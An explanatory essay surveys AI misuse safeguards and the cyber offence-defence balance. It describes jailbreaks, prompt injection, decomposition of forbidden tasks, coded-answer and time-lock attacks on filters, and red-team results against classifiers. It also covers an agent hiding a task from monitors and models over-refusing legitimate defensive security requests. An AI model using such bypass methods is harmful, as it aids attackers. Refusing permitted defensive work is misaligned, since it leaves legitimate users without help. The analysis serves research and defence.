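# Can AI models be reliably constrained against misuse, and is cyber defence keeping pace with attack?

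## What is claimed, and what would count as success

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network or getting help with a biological weapon. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can now write programs, look for flaws in other people's programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These skills are as useful to a ransomware gang as to a hospital's security team, so the companies that build the models add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with misuse.

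People disagree about whether safeguards on AI models work, and about whether cyber defenders are keeping up with attackers now that both have AI. The reassuring view is that safeguards are enough to prevent serious misuse and that attackers have not outpaced defenders. Each claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, safeguards stop determined attackers and defenders are gaining ground. In the weak form, safeguards make misuse harder by enough to matter and attackers are not gaining ground. It is useful to distinguish the two forms because evidence that refutes a strong claim often doesn't refute the weak one.

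### Safeguards and the ways around them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on some requests but not others. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies differ on how many requests it must work on to count as universal.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys them against the interest of its own user. Delo's Slovenian explainer, *Ko AI-agentu podtaknejo navodilo*, singles out AI agents, which are models that can use tools, read files or run commands. The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent has permission to access.

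Companies that host a model on their own computers usually combine several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that label inputs or outputs as harmful so that the system can block them. Account monitoring allows the company to detect suspicious patterns in a customer's activity and ban the customer. Vetted access reserves the riskiest abilities for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The developer Anthropic used vetted access in June 2026, when it released one set of capabilities as two products. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the public version, with classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version for approved users.

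Developers use several layers of safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, but this can also hide faults in individual layers. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several configurations of OpenAI's flagship model on requests for help in evading screening. Every configuration with the full production safeguards refused. An early configuration with the classifiers switched off rarely refused, so the model's own training was contributing very little. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task.

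Refusing every request would be easy but useless. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and it also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Safeguards therefore have to distinguish defenders from attackers, even though both may ask for the same tool.

### Who believes in the safeguards

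The strong form is hard to find stated outright, even by the companies with most reason to state it. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "our strongest safeguards yet". This compares them with earlier safeguards, and it can be true even if they still fail. The same document reports that OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

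The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, often before release, makes the weak form of the claim. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, safeguards "won't prevent all AI misuse", but strong defences on the most capable and most widely used systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It doesn't expect more than a delay, largely because the cost of building a model of any fixed ability falls quickly, so more and more people can build one, and somebody will leave the safeguards off.

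The security writer Bruce Schneier, one of the doubters, wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction meant to keep Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, makes the more general complaint that generative AI systems lack clear behavioural guarantees, so one can speak only of the probability that a model will behave. The consultation also expects limits on access to slow the spread of offensive abilities without stopping it, a position close to AISI's but less hopeful.

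### Three meanings of "reliable"

Much of this disagreement is about what "reliable" means. In one sense, a safeguard is reliable if any single attempt to get past it rarely works. Oathout and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured something like this with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) broke the rules on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%.

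"Reliable" can also mean that a safeguard takes a lot of time, skill or money to break. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new method. Software security has long worked to this standard. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* recalls that the Firefox team never thought it realistic to eliminate every working attack on its browser, and aimed to make attacks so expensive that only groups with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. By that standard, the increase to more than 7 hours is a large improvement and would stop most casual users, but an intelligence service could easily put in that much work.

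In the strictest sense, a model is reliably constrained only if nobody knows a way around its safeguards. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so on its evidence none meets this standard. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. For example, it may refuse 99 out of 100 harmful prompts but still comply within minutes for someone who knows an effective jailbreak.

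People also disagree about what counts as a break. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were bypasses of its safeguards. Anthropic replied, in VPN Central's account, that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Both new models went offline worldwide on June 12, 2026, within hours of Amazon's engineers giving a separate report to the US Commerce Department, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). The government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, and Anthropic (2026) asked for a shared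 standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. The request is reasonable given AISI's warning that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice.

### What repetition does to a low success rate

A low success rate per attempt is less comforting than it looks, because attackers can try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

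1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is about 26%. To hold it down to 5%, a developer would need a *p* of about 0.017%, or one success in nearly 6,000 attempts.

Attempts are often not independent, which can make the formula overstate or understate the danger. Suppose a model always gives way on one harmful request in a hundred and never on the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 300 times still has only a 1% chance, because repeating a request never changes the result. Whenever the rate differs between requests and stays fixed under repetition, using the average in the formula overstates the danger. Scale's percentages are averages over many different prompts, so they can't be used in the formula without adjustment.

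Real attackers seldom just repeat themselves, though. They learn from each refusal and change their approach, so *p* rises as they go, and if they find a universal jailbreak, later attempts no longer depend on chance. Account monitoring limits the number of attempts. An attacker whom the company bans after five attempts at 1% has had about a 5% chance of success, though he can try again from another account. The formula is useful for showing why a 1% success rate is not reassuring, but it predicts the results of real attacks poorly.

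The same arithmetic applies to defending computer networks, where, in the National Academies' words, "attackers need only succeed once". If a firm has 300 exposed machines, each with a 1% chance of falling to some attack, the chance that at least one falls is again 95%. As before, this holds only if the machines fall independently, and those that run the same faulty software tend to fall together.

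### From flaw to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to breach its security. It may go unnoticed for years. Whoever finds it can tell the software's maker or write an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw. The flaw is called a zero-day until the maker has a fix. The fix, called a patch, protects nobody until the people who run the software install it.

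Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* reports that attackers now use autonomous AI frameworks to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it, with no human involved. The defenders' margin is the gap between how long attackers take to produce an exploit and how long defenders take to install the patch. Security analysts track the first delay as time to exploit, which runs from the flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack and is negative if the attack came first.

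Security firms used AI to help find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites, and disclosed them on October 21, 2026. The web security company Cloudflare then saw hacking attempts climb into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, which adds that nobody knows whether those attempts used AI. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does much less to speed up patching when, for example, an office cannot restart its server until the weekend. For this reason, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) calls the old routine of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months "fundamentally broken".

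### Who believes that defenders are gaining

Mozilla makes the boldest claim for defence. In April 2026 it released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found; an earlier collaboration with a weaker model had led to 22. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," wrote Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. He argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that humans could find and machines could not, because an attacker can spend months of expert effort on finding just one. If machines can find everything that humans can, finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, and defenders eventually fix them all because the number is finite. Mozilla's caveat is that AI-written code could become too complex for humans to understand and introduce flaws faster than anyone finds them.

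Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla on the condition that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. That condition is demanding because many organisations, unlike Mozilla, run software whose code and updates they don't control.

Others are optimistic for different reasons. ITPro's *'It's the AI cybersecurity apocalypse for threat actors'* (2026) reports that Leigh McMullen, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a conference, "We've got better AI than the bad guys". In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI is good at the detection defenders need but poor at the deception and creativity serious attackers need. In his view, AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective.

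Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes the opposite view. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's tool gets immediate feedback on whether it has worked, and little is lost if it fails. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and it happens on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender feared. So a human has to weigh each step. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, had already warned that frontier AI might favour attackers, although AI had mostly helped defenders until then.

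The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because both expect attackers to benefit in the near term. Maschmeyer expects this to be a short-term window caused by defenders' slow adoption of AI, and the National Academies' experts think that AI may favour defenders in the long term. The main question is how long the attackers' advantage will last and what they will do in the meantime.

Success also depends on whose defence is meant. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if attackers and defenders improve equally, anyone without the defensive tools ends up worse off. Formal models of the offence-defence balance can make this precise by comparing how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to prevent or contain an attack. If browsers became nearly impregnable while small firms suffered more break-ins, Mozilla's claim would hold, but the small firms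 would be worse off.

### How the two halves connect

Safeguards on hosted models directly affect the race between cyber attack and defence. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards first among the test conditions. An attacker who depends on the public versions of those models would have to get past their safeguards to use the same level of skill.

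Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models. According to Maschmeyer, the models' safeguards blocked the attempt, and the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

Attackers can also avoid safeguards by switching to open-weight models. AISI found that leading open-weight models perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Peter Haigh of the NCSC concluded that during 2027 open models will probably gain skills comparable to those of the models that beat Zero Energy. According to most of the assessments summarised in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, China either has comparable cyber capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. According to Help Net Security's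 *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), investigators found that an autumn 2026 campaign against the European Commission used ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets a language model run attacks largely on its own. ARTEX needs a model to drive it, so its use alone does not show whether the attackers used a model without safeguards or got round the safeguards of one that had them.

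Safeguards could therefore succeed while cyber defence falls behind, or fail while it keeps pace. Perfect safeguards on every hosted model would still leave defenders exposed to attackers who use other models, or none. If defenders installed patches within hours, as the NCSC now advises, attackers using jailbroken models would often find little to exploit.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Theory can show that no filter of a certain kind will be perfect, but such proofs concern the worst case and may reveal little about how hard an attack is in practice. Red-team experiments, in which testers attack a system with permission, do measure that difficulty. They can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, because testers may miss one in the time they have. In experiments on prompt injection, a defence can also perform very well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail badly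 against an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that defence. Records of live use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they include only the misuse a company notices.

Formal models of cyber attack and defence make their assumptions explicit, and their conclusions depend on those assumptions. Controlled tests can overstate or understate what AI models can do. The Zero Energy test had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the AI models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nonetheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Counts of repaired flaws, like Mozilla's 271, don't show how many flaws remain or how many users have installed the fix.

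Case reports describe real attacks but often give very little evidence of AI's role. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed in November 2026 that an attack on the country's welfare department was AI-enabled. He did not say what the AI had done, and his office said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

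Incident statistics are broader, but they don't establish causes. ITPro treats a 34% rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities, from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as a clear sign that attackers are using AI more, but exploitation could rise for other reasons. The statistics also go out of date quickly. In September 2026 Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace of patching. By November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Forecasts hold up even less well, including those made by the people who built the test. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest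 cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

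## What theory says about filtering harmful requests

Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that no safeguard can stop every harmful request. Some of their proofs concern the model's training, and others concern filters around the model, such as classifiers, that check the user's prompt (a prompt filter) or the model's answer (an output filter). The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some support much weaker conclusions than the papers' titles suggest.

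### Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a model with no filters around it. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to any piece of text, *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and *α* is the weight of the bad part before the model reads a prompt. Training makes *α* small, but the weights shift as the model reads. Each sentence that is more likely under the bad part than under the good part increases the bad part's weight, and after enough of these sentences the bad part dominates.

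How many sentences this takes depends on how easy the two parts are to tell apart. Wolf and colleagues measure this with *β*, which is roughly the least that an average sentence from the bad part shifts the odds towards that part, on a logarithmic scale. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and prove that a prompt of

(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average score to within *ε* of the bad part at its best. Suppose that *α* is one in a billion, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1. The formula gives about five sentences. If better training cuts *α* to one in a trillion, the attacker needs only one or two more. These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Other precautions also help only a little: if the developer generates 100 answers and shows the user the best-behaved one, that adds about one sentence.

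In an experiment, prompts of roughly three sentences were enough to make a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model show unwanted traits, though these were mild ones such as disagreeableness. The experiment used a model fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the chat model's own bad part, which nobody knows how to extract. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour altogether (*α* = 0), and it doesn't cover a separate filter that reads the prompt first. Developers can also limit the length of prompts.

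### Filters around the model

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. The theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Even where it does apply, a filter could correctly sort nearly all the programs that people actually send.

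Glukhov and colleagues' argument about output filters avoids the problem of limited memory. Suppose a user asks the model to answer in a code that the user can reverse. The coded answer is as harmful as the original, but a filter that checks only the output can't determine what the text stands for. Some code could turn a forbidden answer into any given harmless text, so a filter that must block every coded version of a forbidden answer has to block everything. The argument requires a model that can apply the code accurately, which was less certain in 2023 than it is now. It also requires a filter that has no access to the user's request, and they concede that the result doesn't hold for filters that check both the request and the output.

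Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study prompt filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it guards, as it usually must to be affordable, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles hide a message so that nobody can read it without a set amount of computation, and using more machines in parallel doesn't shorten the wait. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the ordinary random variation in an innocent-looking prompt. The model can then solve the puzzle and read the request, which the filter doesn't have time to do.

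They prove that a model exists for which no such filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. They built the model for this purpose and admit that its behaviour is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real ones, as when a flaw once thought theoretical let a thief steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) offers some support, reporting that other researchers used the same gap in computing power to get past the filters on several deployed chatbots.

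Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result matters only where harm is hard to recognise, because, as they note, an output filter is otherwise trivial to build. Their example of such harm is a cost-cutting business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of client.

They conclude that filters with no access to the model's inner workings can't provide safety. This doesn't rule out activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states instead of its text. It also doesn't rule out a model that judges requests well by itself, though such a model would face the problem that Wolf and colleagues describe.

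A later proof is less relevant to filters. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. He proves that for any checker there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it can't verify, and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. But the unverifiable statements in his proof are about how long a program has to be to print a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. His conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from this theorem alone.

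### Harmful wholes built from permitted parts

Even a filter that classified every message correctly could fail, because a user may be able to split a forbidden task into parts that are all permitted, which researchers call decomposition. For example, a school's AI tutor might refuse to write pupils' essays. A pupil could still ask it, in separate conversations, for a paragraph on bread prices in 1789, a paragraph on the French king's debts and some advice on linking paragraphs. A good tutor should answer all of these requests, and the pupil would then have an essay.

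Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about ransomware, since many of its functions are ordinary code. They add that the attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the pieces, which a novice may not. In the extreme case, an attacker who gets only single letters from a model learns nothing from it.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) is an early test that combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that mostly complies. One task was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote a sound program, without any mention of a flaw, and the weak model then added the flaw. In the most striking pairing, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 cases, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of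 the time alone and 50% with Opus. Hacking scripts are harder to divide by hand, so the weak model proposed related harmless tasks for the capable one to solve, and the best success rate rose from 11% to 22%.

The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and an AI model wrote the test cases. The more important finding is that the capable model received no requests it should have refused, so better refusal training wouldn't have helped.

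Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, later tested decomposition on harder material. They selected 50 multiple-choice biology questions from 4,800 candidates, choosing ones that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, 19% under the best of the ordinary jailbreaks, and 45% with decomposition. Decomposition reached 51% when the researchers had trained the weak model to divide questions well. The rise from 1.3% overstates the benefit to an attacker, who could have beaten 1.3% by guessing. Decomposition also had no advantage over ordinary jailbreaks against less guarded models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions when asked directly, and ordinary jailbreaks raised that slightly more than decomposition did.

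The obvious defence is to monitor accounts. Brown and colleagues propose a "stateful" monitor that adds up the evidence from all of a user's requests. But more history may not be enough by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. In the method that Jones and colleagues tested, the harmful step takes place on a model the attacker controls, so even a complete record of the capable model's answers might contain only ordinary programming.

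*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that proper defences against decomposition will inevitably make models less useful to innocent users. This seems right, at least for defences that withhold answers, because the pieces of information an attacker needs are often ones that many other people need too.

### Why cyber requests are the hardest case

In cybersecurity, a filter may be unable to judge even a single, complete request correctly. Someone checking whether a known flaw would let intruders into her own network may send exactly the same words as an intruder. A filter that sees only the words has to treat the two alike, so it either helps the intruder or refuses the owner. More computing power might solve the problem in Ball and colleagues' case, but it can't solve this one, because the text doesn't show whether the sender owns the network.

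Many requests are also ambiguous. Vassilev's example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history, a student's question about cryptography or a request for attack instructions.

Current models often respond to this uncertainty by refusing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate defensive requests that contained security-sensitive terms. For example, a defender who wants to remove an intruder has to ask how intruders keep their access, and an attacker might ask the same thing.

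Refusals can also have little to do with how dangerous a request is. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in settings such as healthcare and the power grid, where it argues they should always refuse to help with an attack. Their refusals depended almost entirely on the wording of the request and hardly at all on the target. Considering the target would be an improvement, but hospitals also pay people to test their security, so a request to attack one may be legitimate. The user can claim to have permission, and the model has no reliable way to check.

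*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers stop guessing at intent and rate each request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This is a sensible way to set a policy, and it makes the trade-off explicit. But an attacker and a system's owner who send the same request still get the same answer. To treat them differently, a developer needs information from outside the text, such as the result of an identity check.

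The rarity of attackers makes the trade-off worse. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly 99% of the blocked requests would be innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore measures monitors by how much misuse they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms, since companies can interrupt only a small fraction of innocent traffic.

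### Does a filter have to be perfect?

The theorems give very little indication of how hard it is to break a real safeguard. Wolf and colleagues calculate how long an attacker's prompt has to be, not how hard it is to find. Ball and colleagues describe an attack that is easy to carry out, but on a model they designed to be vulnerable to it. Vassilev points out that his proof does not give attackers a method.

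Tests of existing attacks are more encouraging. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks on models with input and output filters, which normally surround models in use but which earlier studies had left out. Nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. However, a developer who ran every filter at once would also block more innocent requests, and attackers can design new techniques with the filters in mind. Still, the results show that an impossibility proof is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed.

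Security engineers have never needed perfect defences. Companies run antivirus programs even though, by Rice's theorem, none can recognise all malicious software. Glukhov and colleagues draw the same lesson and want developers to treat misuse as a security problem, using methods such as access controls and user monitoring. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of his proof, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating frequently and preparing to recover quickly. His goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

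I find this reply convincing for most misuse, but it fails in two situations.

Quick recovery is little use where a single successful attack can cause irreversible harm. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can take back working instructions for a dangerous pathogen once someone has obtained them. Making safeguards harder to break still reduces the number of people who will try, but it won't stop a group that wants the result badly enough to commit the necessary resources.

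The other case is where attackers can share the method. The AISI expert who needed more than 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak had to find it only once. If 100 people used it, that would average about four minutes of work per person, and most of them would need no expertise. Vassilev makes a similar point about exploits, which attackers soon reuse on other systems with the same weakness. A company that hosts its own model can fix the weakness as soon as it learns of it, so the value of a shared method to attackers depends on how long it keeps working. Decomposition is harder to fix this way, because each answer is one that the company wants its model to give.

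## Red-team experiments on safeguards against jailbreaks

Someone has to attack a real safeguard to find out how hard it is to break, because impossibility proofs don't measure this. Since 2025, companies, government testers and academics have published the results of many such attacks. The best safeguards now take far more effort to break than the best ones did in 2024, but experts still break them, and some leading models remain very easy to jailbreak.

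### Inside a classifier system

Anthropic's classifiers are a good example of how these systems work because the company has published accounts of two generations of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude then uses the rules to write many artificial requests and answers, both acceptable and forbidden. The company adds variety by translating these examples into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

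Finally, Anthropic trains two classifiers on the examples. An input classifier checks what the user asks, an output classifier checks what the model answers, and either can block the exchange. To reduce false alarms, the company also trains both on harmless queries from a contractor. The main attraction of this method is that the company can respond quickly to a new kind of attack by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without first collecting real cases.

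Anthropic first tested a prototype by giving outsiders ten forbidden questions and offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to all ten with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. This makes the result less impressive, since it is much easier to build a safeguard that nobody can break if it doesn't also have to be practical.

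A revised version of the classifiers was more practical. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

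The participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weaknesses those people found. But real attackers can take longer than a week.

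### The second generation

Two government bodies, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Anthropic changed the design of the system as a result.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two kinds of attack that still worked on the old design. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through the prompt in harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. In the other, the model answered in code, with innocent words standing for dangerous ones. The second attack puts Glukhov and colleagues' argument about coded answers into practice. Anthropic next built a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together, so that argument doesn't apply to it. Human testers' attacks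 on it succeeded less than half as often as before, but it used 50% more computation.

To reduce the compute required, Anthropic split the work into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, so the company can set that stage to flag exchanges on slight suspicion. The savings are large because most conversations are obviously harmless. If the second stage examines one exchange in 50, for example, it uses 98% less compute than if it examined every exchange.

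The first stage in the final design is an activation probe, which checks the model's internal states for signs of harmful content. The model computes these states anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has more control over a prompt's wording than over the model's internal representation of it. In its tests, the probe and the ordinary classifier each caught some attacks that the other missed, so the second stage combines them. Ball and colleagues' theorem about hidden requests does not apply to a probe, because the probe reads the states of the same model that decodes the requests.

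During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 per million at the first generation's rate. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required. If attackers send one request in 10,000, the system still blocks at least five harmless requests for each malicious one it blocks.

Testers then spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts attacking the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is weaker evidence of progress than it first appears, since the first generation had also survived a long test before the public broke it. Suppose that a system's universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public test. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is then

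*e*^(−1,700/3,700) ≈ 63%.

A system no better than the first would probably have passed too, though this calculation is rough because the two groups of testers may have differed in skill and motivation. Better evidence for the new design is that the exchange classifier more than halved successful attacks, and that the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt was the lowest of any system Anthropic had tested.

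### A similar design at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. Activation classifiers monitor the internal states of the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they write. If the classifiers detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the answer before the user sees any more of it, and a separate check determines whether to block it. Other automated systems scan for patterns across conversations. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the layers are less likely to miss the same things.

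OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It concentrates on these jailbreaks, which work on almost every request, because a serious cyberattack requires dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Even if a jailbreak worked on 95% of requests and each request were independent, an attacker would have only a 0.6% chance of making 100 requests without a refusal. The attacker could rephrase refused requests, but each refusal would slow the attack and give the company another chance to notice it.

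Safeguards appear to disrupt legitimate users more in cybersecurity than Anthropic's figure of 0.05% would suggest. The system for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, blocks about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledges that this causes problems for innocent users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic's classifiers mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where fewer innocent people need the information that an attacker wants.

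### Defences that had looked almost perfect

Academic researchers have proposed many other defences, often with excellent test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, tailored an attack to each of 12 such defences. The designers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the 12, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

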